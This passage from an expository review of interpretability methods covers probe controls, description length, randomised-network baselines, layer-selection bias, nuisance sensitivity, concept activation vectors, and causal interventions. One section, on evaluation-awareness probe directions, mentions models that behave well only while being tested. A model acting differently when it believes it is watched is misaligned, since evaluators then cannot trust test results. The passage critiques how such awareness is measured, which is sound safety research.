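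Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network might make information easier to extract without adding any, and they recommend that future work on probes define ease of extraction more rigorously. I think they are right about unlimited probes, but their argument still allows limited probes to be useful.

Voita and Titov (2020) had already proposed a measure called description length in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits they take. The description length is the total number of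 bits sent.

This invented example has two networks and 1,000 labels, half of them "capital". The probabilities are those the probe gives to the correct label.

| Labels sent | Network A: probability | Network A: bits | Network B: probability | Network B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0.50 (no probe yet) | 100.0 | 0.50 (no probe yet) | 100.0 |
| Next 100 | 0.80 | 32.2 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
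| Next 200 | 0.90 | 30.4 | 0.60 | 147.4 |
| Last 600 | 0.95 | 44.4 | 0.95 | 44.4 |
| Total | | 207.0 | | 391.8 |

The final probes are equally accurate, so accuracy wouldn't distinguish the networks. But the labels take nearly twice as many bits to send with network B, because its probe needed many more examples to find the pattern.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using description length. ELMo's lowest layer has one fixed vector per word. With a large probe, accuracy there was 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, presumably because a word's random tag never changes, while the real tag for a word like "love" depends on the sentence. Description length was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. At this layer, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, and description length for none. One layer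 up, accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, a gap of less than six points, but description length differed fivefold, at 96 kilobits against 515.

Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, a probe on the first layer above the word vectors scored 97.8% when the network was trained and 95.7% when its weights were random, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Each length means little alone because it depends on the number of labels and the type of probe, but the difference between them is evidence that training made the tags easier to read.

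### Untrained networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which reported the working sentiment probe on an untrained BERT, also turns the comparison with untrained networks into a significance test. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculates

p-value = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

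The paper uses 20 random copies, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats all twenty. If one copy matches it, the p-value is 0.095.

For sentiment, the team used 1,000 film-review sentences and averaged BERT's activations over each sentence. Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the probes on random copies. The large effects measured against guessing were therefore mostly not due to training. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the advantage over random copies grew in the later layers and a test with only 20 copies can easily miss a modest difference.

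Some findings passed the same test. On part-of-speech tags for 500 sentences, BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies, though the margin was much smaller than over a baseline that always picks the most common tag. The team also probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the coordinates of places. Its final layers beat the randomised copies by about 25 standard deviations.

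The test supports different conclusions depending on which parts of the network are randomised. The place-name experiment kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so it measured what those layers added. This could matter a great deal for "capital city", because vectors built from simple word counts already contain a rough country–capital direction. A fully random network would lack that direction, so if the probe did better on the trained network, that would show only that training had put the information somewhere in the network.

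Some forms of randomisation are useless as baselines for some probes. The paper lists random rotations of the activations as a possible baseline, but a linear probe can rotate its weights to match and get exactly the same score, so the trained network could never beat this baseline. Rotation works better for testing claims about single neurons, because it mixes the neurons together. Untrained networks have also produced plausible sparse autoencoder features and causal maps, so those methods need a randomised baseline too.

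### Excluding trivial cases

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg address the same problem in how they define a model of the world. The function that reads the concept from the activations must be simple, for instance linear, and people must be able to describe the concept simply. Otherwise anyone could call whatever the network computes a model of the world and be right by definition.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it from the input, which excludes more than one might expect. Suppose a network receives a pendulum's angle at regular intervals and predicts the next one. A linear probe might read the pendulum's speed from the network's activations, even though speed was never an input. But speed is roughly the difference between the last two angles divided by the time between them, which is a linear function of the input, so the network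 may only have kept its last two inputs. They cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens that extends this idea to many complicated systems, whose full state can be reconstructed from a long enough run of partial observations.

The condition can also exclude too much if taken literally. If the input has a separate slot for every word in the vocabulary, a linear function can give each word its own label, so some function can always read "capital city" from the input by listing the capitals. A more useful test is whether a simple probe trained on some cities does better on new cities when given activations than when given the input. Where the input and the activations have very different numbers of dimensions, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest using a random function that turns inputs into activations of the right size. If a probe can't read the concept from that function's output, this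 would strongly suggest that the real network helped make the concept readable.

They apply a matching condition to the output, calling a model "emergent" only if no equally simple function could read it from what the network produces. If a company trains a network to sort reviews into positive and negative, a sentiment direction inside it is no surprise, because the task required one. The direction may be real and useful, but finding it is little evidence of what networks learn beyond what their training task requires.

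### Choosing the best layer

All these controls can fail if the researcher uses the test data to decide what to report. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called this "double dipping", meaning using the same data to select something and to analyse what was selected. They found spurious effects when they applied common brain-imaging analyses to pure noise, including analyses that look for patterns across many locations, much as a probe does.

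The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a simulation with four experimental conditions, A to D, and a brain region chosen because it responded more to A than to D. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the chosen region showed a significant difference (p < 0.01). Choosing locations with a strong response to A favours those where noise raised that response, and the same noise then makes A look stronger than B. The distortion disappeared when the region was chosen using independent data.

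Choosing a layer works the same way. Suppose a researcher has 50 capitals and 50 other cities, and a model with 30 layers, none of which carries any signal. She takes one fixed direction from each layer and computes its AUROC. With m positive and n negative cases and no signal, the standard error is

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)] = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058.

If the concept isn't there, a single direction will usually have an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.61. If the sign is free, a researcher can also flip a direction, which turns 0.37 into 0.63. The best of 30 independent directions will then typically be about 2.3 standard errors from 0.5, and she will report an AUROC of about 0.63.

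If she had fixed one layer and treated anything outside 0.39 to 0.61 as a discovery, the chance of a false positive would have been about 5%. Searching 30 layers raises it to 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Even if a real concept would always produce a positive result, getting one now multiplies the odds that the concept is real by only 1.3, instead of 20. Neighbouring layers in a real network resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller. Searching thousands of features can make it much larger. With 10,000 independent features, the best AUROC would be about 0.73 by chance alone.

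The simplest remedy is again to split the data. She chooses the layer, the sign and the probe's settings on the validation set, then scores only that choice on the test set. In the example, the selected direction's expected AUROC on new cities is 0.5. More test cases also help. With 500 cities of each kind, the standard error is 0.018, and the best of 30 useless directions would reach only about 0.54.

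In practice, the sets are not always kept separate. Hewitt and Liang reported accuracy on the same validation set they used to decide when to stop training. Voita and Titov used the test set instead for this reason. Reusing the validation set probably had little effect on the main results, because it had about 40,000 words, but it could matter with 100 cities.

If there is too little data to split, the researcher can report every layer and correct for the number of tests, a remedy that Discover magazine quoted from the 2009 paper. With the 5% threshold divided by 30, a layer in the example would need an AUROC of about 0.68 to count. The correction also applies to tests against untrained networks. BERT has 12 layers, so a claim that one of them passes would need a p-value of about 0.004 or lower, which requires at least 239 random copies rather than 20.

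Researchers can sometimes use the same data twice without error. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* criticises blanket bans on doing so and quotes Kriegeskorte and colleagues' own qualification that the problem arises when the test result isn't independent of the selection. A researcher who picks the layer with the most varied activations, without looking at the labels, can test that layer on the same cities.

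When the selection does use the labels, she can include that selection in the control. She shuffles the labels among the cities, repeats the entire search over layers and signs, and records the best AUROC, a thousand times over. The best AUROC with the real labels has to be higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones. This also accounts for the similarity between layers, since the shuffled searches run on the same activations.

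## Separating the concept from what varies with it

The fame-tracking model from the first section would pass the controls described so far. Capitals tend to be famous, so a probe trained on a list of capitals would do well on new cities and beat probes trained on shuffled labels or on an untrained network. These controls can show that a probe's score reflects something the network learned, but not that the network learned the concept named in the label.

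### Two scores with the same AUROC

A nuisance is an attribute that is distinct from the target concept but tends to occur with it, as fame does with being a capital city. Klein gives a small example of why accuracy can fail to reveal a nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the target T is 1 if the reviewer liked the service and 0 if not, and the nuisance N is 1 if the reviewer liked the food and 0 if not. The example compares two scores, s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N.

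| Review | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But changing only the sentence about the food, from bad to good, leaves s₁ the same and raises s₂ by 0.5. When food and service are unrelated, the average gap in s₂ between reviews with good and bad service is 1, so this edit moves s₂ by half that gap. A larger test set wouldn't distinguish the two scores by AUROC, because they have the same AUROC on any mixture of these four kinds of review.

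The same is true for any weight on N between 0 and 1. With a weight above 1, s₂ puts some pairs in the wrong order, but such pairs can be rare. Suppose the weight is 1.5, so that the food matters more than the service, and food and service agree in 90% of reviews of each kind. Then s₂ puts 1% of pairs in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0.99. Even a score that ignores the service, s = N, has an AUROC of 0.90 on these reviews.

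### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have long had a similar problem. A questionnaire about anxiety may partly measure depression, since the two often occur together, and there is no independent record of who is anxious to check it against. Klein takes the remedy from psychology. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote about construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named concept. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske distinguished two kinds of evidence for it: convergent evidence that a score agrees with other signs of the same concept, and discriminant evidence that it doesn't also follow a different concept.

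A good score can still correlate with a nuisance variable. Even a perfect measure of service will correlate with food quality if restaurants with good service tend to have good food. The score is suspect if it still depends on the food among reviews that agree about the service. In the invented example from the first section, Paris scored well above Canberra among the capitals, and Sydney well above Mombasa among the other cities. The more famous city scored higher in each pair, so the score may depend on fame, which the AUROC doesn't show.

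Klein measures this dependence in two ways. The first, leakage, needs only labels for the nuisance. Klein computes the AUROC of the score for predicting the nuisance within each of the two target classes, then averages the two AUROCs' distances from 0.5. Leakage is 0 for s₁ and 0.5, the maximum, for s₂.

The second measure, nuisance sensitivity, is computed from pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance. It is the average change in score within each pair, divided by the average score gap between the target's two classes in data where target and nuisance are unrelated. It is positive if the score moves towards the class that the nuisance usually accompanied in training. A sensitivity of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target would. For s₂, the sensitivity is 0.5.

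### Equally accurate probes compared

To see how much this matters in practice, Klein tested four pairs of target and nuisance:

- whether a restaurant review is positive about the service, with its opinion of the food as the nuisance
- whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, with the person's gender as the nuisance
- whether an Amazon review is negative, with words such as "not" and "never" as the nuisance
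- whether an Amazon review is negative, with first-person words such as "I" and "my" as the nuisance.

People had already written the edited restaurant reviews. For the other pairs, a language model changed only the nuisance, such as by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models judged the edits and together accepted from 41% (for food) to 93% (for gender). Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much a score moves when neither the target nor the nuisance changes.

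For each pair, Klein fitted 70 standard probes on each of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer, fitting method and settings. In the main training sets, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of examples. This is close to the original biography data, in which 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women.

The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. The last three columns show the sensitivity of the probes chosen under different selection rules.

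| Target and nuisance | Model | Range among equally accurate probes | Picked for accuracy | Picked on conflicting cases | Same rule, with nuisance-erased probes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | Qwen | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Gemma | 0.25 to 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | Qwen | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| | Gemma | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
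| Sentiment and negation | Qwen | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| | Gemma | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment and first person | Qwen | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | Gemma | 0.06 to 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

For some of the "service" probes on Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the score more than 80% of the way to the other class. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. But a placebo edit changes less text than a full rewrite of the food sentence, so the comparison makes the service probes look somewhat worse than they are.

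Accuracy didn't predict which probes had this problem. Across the four pairs and two models, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Convergent evidence didn't identify them either, because a score can respond fully to its target and also to something else. Across training sets, editing the opinion of the service moved the scores of all the most accurate service probes by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between classes, whether their sensitivity to food was −0.10 or 0.89.

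An extra test with toxic comments had a more worrying result. The nuisance was whether the comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people, and it again matched the target in 90% of the training cases. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94, but more often than not they ranked a harmless comment that mentioned one of these groups as more toxic than a toxic comment that mentioned neither. The two judges rejected most of the edited texts in this test, but this finding doesn't depend on them.

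### Where the sensitivity comes from

The two Amazon tests help separate the possible causes. In the original reviews, negation words appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both, at 66% and 68%. Klein built training sets in which each nuisance matched the target equally often. Typical sensitivity was then higher for first-person words (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06), although negation was more strongly linked to the target in the original reviews. The probes had picked up a connection between first-person words and the target that existed only in their training data.

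Training on data in which the target and nuisance were unrelated removed most of the systematic shift. Sensitivity among the most accurate probes was then within 0.08 of zero for gender and both Amazon nuisances. For food, it was lower than before but still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 on Qwen. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out in the average. When Klein ignored the sign of each change, food edits typically moved Qwen's service score by 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits.

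Even with balanced data, a direction found for one attribute can remain sensitive to the other because the model's directions for the two may overlap. If good food and good service shift activations in similar directions, the difference between the average activations for good and bad service also points partly along the food direction. In these models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A probe can sometimes find a better direction than this difference, but balancing the labels doesn't guarantee it.

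Better selection rules can help when a researcher has to use unbalanced data. The conflict rule in the table picks the probe with the best AUROC on development cases where the target and nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food. In the three pairs where the usual choice was sensitive, this lowered sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 and reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. The rule is only a stress test, because s₂ passes it, and so does a score that reverses the nuisance.

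To build a nuisance-erased probe, the researcher measures how the average activation differs with the nuisance within each class of the target, removes those directions from the activations, and then trains the probe on the target. When these probes were available, the conflict rule always picked one, and sensitivity fell in every setting, by 0.04 to 0.34. The average drop in AUROC was at most 0.007. Sensitivity to food still didn't reach zero, and the method protects only against nuisances the researcher has labeled. Klein studied linear probes on two fairly small models, and the results concern which features of the text a score tracks, not how the model uses those features.

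### Concept activation vectors

Image researchers noticed related problems earlier. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector, the direction of a linear probe trained to tell images of a concept, such as stripes, from other images. Their TCAV score for a class such as "zebra" is the share of zebra images for which a small step along the "stripes" vector raises the network's output for "zebra".

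In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much these vectors depend on the example images in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. For one scene-classification network, they found two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one using images from ADE20k and the other using images from Pascal. The ADE20k vectors had an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k, and the Pascal vectors had an average of 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

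Such a low similarity doesn't prove that the vectors measure different things. If an activation stores the same fact in two of its numbers, a direction along the first and a direction along the second are at right angles but always give the same score. Stronger evidence comes from how the choice of images changed explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a simpler method, which explains classes by the concepts that go with them, and found that "dog" helped to explain the class "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, so the difference probably reflects the photographs more than the network.

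In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues went further by building images for which they knew the right answer. They trained networks on simple coloured shapes, with one class defined as striped triangles of any colour. When colour and shape were unrelated in training, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for this class. In another version, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The "red" and "triangle" vectors were then more similar, and "red" got a high TCAV score too.

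The second network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red. This shows that the network didn't need red, since many of the triangles were other colours. It may still have used red as a clue, because red never appeared without a triangle in that data. In a third version, where red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were nearly the same. No probe could separate those two concepts without further assumptions, because their labels are identical.

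The choice of images without the concept also affects a probe's accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and probed it for 12 features that doctors use, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The probes were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random skin images, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when experts had marked the negative images as lacking the feature altogether.

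This made the vectors harder to interpret. The vector for regular blood vessels was now most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, which should be its opposite. The two probes shared a set of negative images without any such vessels, so both could succeed by detecting vessels of either kind. Nicolson and colleagues doubted that the vectors represented the named features, so they judged the TCAV scores for the medical features uninterpretable. A researcher could easily have taken those scores as confirmation, because irregular features tended to count towards cancer, as a doctor would expect.

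### A car probe that has never seen a car

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found a simple way to show that a probe's accuracy can mean little. For the concept "car", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with cars and 50 without. They ran it on more images without cars until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. Then they trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from the original 50 images without cars. The second probe's training data therefore included no images labelled as containing a car.

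Across 148 concepts, the second kind of probe detected the concept in new images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the similarity between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that tend to appear in the same rooms, was 0.44. Images generated to strongly activate the ordinary car probe showed vegetation and stretches of road.

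The experiment shows that a probe can detect a concept with 74% accuracy without being trained on any examples of it, so accuracy doesn't prove that a probe has found the concept. The experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy is spurious. Although 74% is more than three quarters of the way from 50% to 81%, we can't conclude that most of that accuracy comes from backgrounds. The second probe was trained on the first probe's false alarms, which score high on the first probe by definition, so it will partly copy the first. Some false alarms may also share real features with the concept, as a bus shares wheels with a car.

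Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also report ways to reduce the problem. One is to train the probe to predict where in the image the object is, using outlines drawn by people, so that the probe is penalized for responding to a road outside the outline. Another is to give a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image. Some ordinary probes for "building" had relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky, and probes that used the same weights at every position did this much less.

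### Testing several concepts at once

Most of these studies look for one concept at a time. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead generated about 380,000 sentences with known labels for four attributes: active or passive voice, past or present tense, sentiment, and subject area. They could control how often two attributes, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They compared linear probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

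The probes matched the labels better than the autoencoder features did, except when the two attributes were almost perfectly correlated. Their match with the labels stayed steady until the correlation in the training data reached 0.5, then declined. However, a score can match its own labels steadily while it becomes more sensitive to something else. In one of Klein's training sets, the nuisance matches the target in 70% of cases, which is a correlation of only 0.4. The most accurate service probes on Qwen already had sensitivities to food of 0.15 to 0.54 in that setting.

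The autoencoders also seemed to separate the concepts well when judged only by correlation. Most features correlated with a single concept, although each concept was usually spread over about ten features. Mueller and colleagues then raised the feature that best matched each concept to five times its highest normal activation and used probes at the model's final layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. This strengthened the target concept, but often changed several unrelated concepts too.

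The summary measure was the change in the target divided by the total change in the values of the other concepts. Its average ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across autoencoders and settings. About eight other values could be affected, such as "past tense" or "science", so at a ratio of 0.25 each typically changed about half as much as the target. Side effects of this size would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to change only the target.

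Mueller and colleagues found almost no sign that interference between features explains this. Raising two features together had nearly the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. Each feature had side effects of its own, which the very large increase may have made worse than they would be within the normal range. Still, the result shows that a feature can pass a correlational test for separate concepts and then fail a test that changes the feature itself. Klein's study tested a different requirement by editing the text and checking whether the score responded to the wrong attribute.

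### When the prompt decides the result

A direction found by contrasting two sets of prompts has a similar problem, because anything that differs between the sets can affect it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined this problem for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test. Evaluation awareness matters for safety because tests are misleading if a model behaves well only while taking them.

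The usual method averages a model's activations over prompts that announce a test and over prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference between the two averages is the direction. At each layer, researchers then use AUROC to measure how well the direction separates 400 other texts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. The model's score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Some researchers have compared this score across models to study whether larger ones are more aware of tests.

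But there are many ways to announce a test. Noël wrote six test framings and six ordinary-use framings and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the tasks inside them identical. He scored four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with each pair. The correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

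Changing only one side of the contrast reversed the result. One test framing described a trial watched by human overseers. Its correlation was +0.94 when paired with a framing in which the model was partway through a job for a user, but −0.82 when paired with one about a private everyday chat. Correlations based on four models are normally very unreliable, so Noël split the 400 texts in half at random and repeated the analysis. The slopes for the 36 pairs correlated at 0.78 between halves, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using half the data. The upward or downward trend was therefore a fairly stable effect of the prompts, not just noise from the choice of texts.

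This can explain how two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. In 2025, Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues reported that scores rose with model size, and in 2026 Archit Manek reported that they fell. Both correlations lie within the range Noël got from a single set of models. The 2025 result held up when Noël corrected for choosing the best layer, with the correlation falling only from 0.60 to 0.56, but he couldn't run the stronger check on that study's directions.

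### Why more prompts help and more test items don't

Noël divided the variation in all the scores by source, and differences between models accounted for 0.8% of it. Different prompts favoured different models, so the choice of prompt changed the models' order as well as their scores. Agreement among the 36 pairs on how the models ranked was 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

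Psychologists use generalizability theory to work out how much a score depends on choices like these. For k prompts and n sets of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₚ/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn)).

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₚ measures how much the differences between models change with the prompt, σ²ₘᵢ does the same for test items, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means the comparison would give the same result with other prompts and items, and 0.80 is a common standard.

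With one prompt pair and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Adding items shrinks only the terms divided by n, which leaves the large prompt term unchanged. Even unlimited items would therefore raise the reliability only to 0.021. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.541, because disagreement between items would then be the main problem. About nine prompts would reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, but Noël measured smaller differences.

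These numbers come from only four models in one family. When Noël repeated the experiment on two other families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, some correlations were again positive and others negative, and prompts again mattered more than items. The reliability of a single-prompt comparison varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families, so the exact values don't generalize.

### A direction without the concept

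Even a good set of prompts can't make up for a poor set of test texts. In the 400 texts used in these studies, the "test" cases were artificial multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" cases were real user requests. A simple classifier that counted words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Text format is therefore a nuisance variable that is almost perfectly correlated with the target.

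Noël used a test similar to the control task to measure how well a direction could do without any information about evaluation. Manek had built his direction from 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letters swapped, by averaging the difference in activations between the versions. Noël randomly chose whether to reverse the sign of each difference before averaging, and kept everything else the same. The resulting direction lacked the meaning that the labels had given Manek's.

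Across four models and two prompt formats, these meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. They can score well because the two kinds of text differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction often separates them. Picking the best layer and ignoring the sign raise their scores further. With one format, one model's published score was at least two standard deviations above its control. Two other models met that threshold with the other format, but no model met it with both.

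Noël states explicitly that these results concern the method of measurement, not whether models can recognise tests. Even if a model represented the difference between a test and ordinary use very clearly, this score would be a poor way to detect that or to compare the model with others. Researchers also commonly use contrasts between prompts to find directions for truthfulness and refusal. In a smaller check that included refusal, only 3 of 11 model-concept combinations scored at least two standard deviations above the control.

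### What to report

A report on a concept probe should name the other attributes that a reader could reasonably suspect the probe of measuring. For each one, it should state how often the attribute occurred with the target in the training data and how much the probe's score depends on it within each class. Where possible, it should also compare the effect of edits that change only that attribute with the effect of placebo edits of similar size. Klein treats passing these tests as necessary but not as proof of construct validity, since nobody can test every such attribute.

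The report also needs to describe the examples and prompts, including where the negative examples came from. If the direction depends on a contrast between prompts, Noël recommends pairing several versions of one side with several versions of the other and publishing the score for every pair, along with the score of a direction without the concept. The report should include small technical choices too, such as which layers and words the researcher included. They accounted for 27.5% of the variation in one of Noël's analyses, and at one point a difference in how files stored line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

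A hypothetical report on the concept "capital city" might give an AUROC of 0.94 for separating capitals from other cities, measured on 400 unseen cities. It might add that 70% of the capitals in the training data were famous, compared with 30% of the other cities, and that the score predicted fame with an AUROC of 0.58 among capitals and 0.61 among other cities. It might also say that making a fictional city famous without changing its political status moved the score by 15% of the gap between capitals and other cities, compared with 3% for placebo edits. The effect of fame ranged from 8% to 31% across twelve sentence templates. If the researcher had no cases like Amsterdam and The Hague, where the capital is not the seat of government, she should also say that the direction may track seats of government.

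## Testing whether the model uses the concept

A probe for "capital city" could pass every test described so far and still detect information that the model doesn't use. To check, researchers can erase that information from the activations during a run, or replace it with the corresponding information from another input.

### Erasing a direction

Suppose a probe has found a direction w for "capital city", scaled to length 1. To erase it, the researcher replaces each activation h with

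h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Every city now has the same position along w, so this probe can't distinguish Paris from Lyon. Other directions may still carry the information, so she trains a new probe on the altered activations, erases its direction too, and repeats until linear probes do no better than guessing. Then she lets the model finish its run. If the model was using the information, it should get worse at continuing sentences that depend on it.

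Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether BERT needs information such as part of speech to predict words. They found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the task. How well a probe can decode a concept is therefore a poor guide to whether the model relies on it.

If the directions for "capital city" and fame overlap, erasing the "capital city" direction also removes some information about fame, and the model may get worse for that reason. Erasing any direction also disturbs the activations a little, so the researcher should compare the drop in performance with the drop from erasing the same number of random directions.

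Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a concept, because the model can still do well after they erase one copy of it. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues described a "hydra effect", in which removing components that had seemed important left a model's behaviour unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this to redundant pathways, each of which can produce the behaviour on its own.

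### Swapping a state between two runs

A swap tests a more specific claim, because the researcher has to predict a new output and not just some loss of performance. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and she hypothesizes that it first computes a + b and then adds c. She runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and saves the state she thinks holds a + b. Then she runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and puts the saved state in the same place. If she is right, the network now adds 9 and 3, so it outputs 12 instead of 6.

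However, an output of 12 doesn't show that the state holds a + b. Each number in 1 + 2 + 3 is three less than its counterpart in 4 + 5 + 6, so replacing any two with their counterparts gives 12. Taking the state from 4 + 7 + 9 is a much better test.

| What the swapped state holds | Output with a state from 4 + 5 + 6 | Output with a state from 4 + 7 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
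| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. It copies the state from the source run into the base run. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the one the hypothesis predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) treats a high value as a sign that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

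Swap accuracy needs a baseline, just as probe accuracy does. If half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, swaps that have no effect will still score 50%.

### Finding where the state is

In the addition example, the researcher already knew which part of the activation to swap. In practice she has to find it, and a single neuron rarely holds a whole intermediate result. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a system, such as (a + b) + c, correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use it to describe erasure, swapping and several other methods in common terms. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that correct predictions about interventions don't by themselves establish where the network represents each variable.

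An alignment map makes that connection. It is an invertible function φ that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for a variable such as a + b. An interchange intervention then has three steps:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and apply φ to both activations.
2. In the base's list, replace the numbers that stand for a + b with the source's.
3. Apply the inverse of φ to turn the list back into an activation, and finish the base run.

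The most common way to find φ is distributed alignment search, which considers only rotations. It adjusts the rotation until the outputs after swaps match the predictions as often as possible. If the variable lies along a single direction w of length 1, the swap amounts to

h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)w,

which gives the base the source's score and leaves everything at right angles to w alone.

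*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a successful search for the steps of an algorithm inside a neural network. The network received two pairs of objects and had to classify the pairs as alike if both contained matching objects or neither did. An obvious algorithm determines whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The researchers couldn't find these intermediate results in any set of neurons, but they found them after rotating the activations.

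The search carries a risk similar to that of probes. It trains φ on the hypothesis's own predictions, much as probe training uses human labels, so a sufficiently powerful φ could learn the algorithm itself.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this risk is as bad as it could be when φ can be any invertible function. Given five assumptions, a map exists under which any network matches any algorithm for the task on every swap. The assumptions are:

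- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits its layers.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. For example, the team shows that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfies the second one if its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision.

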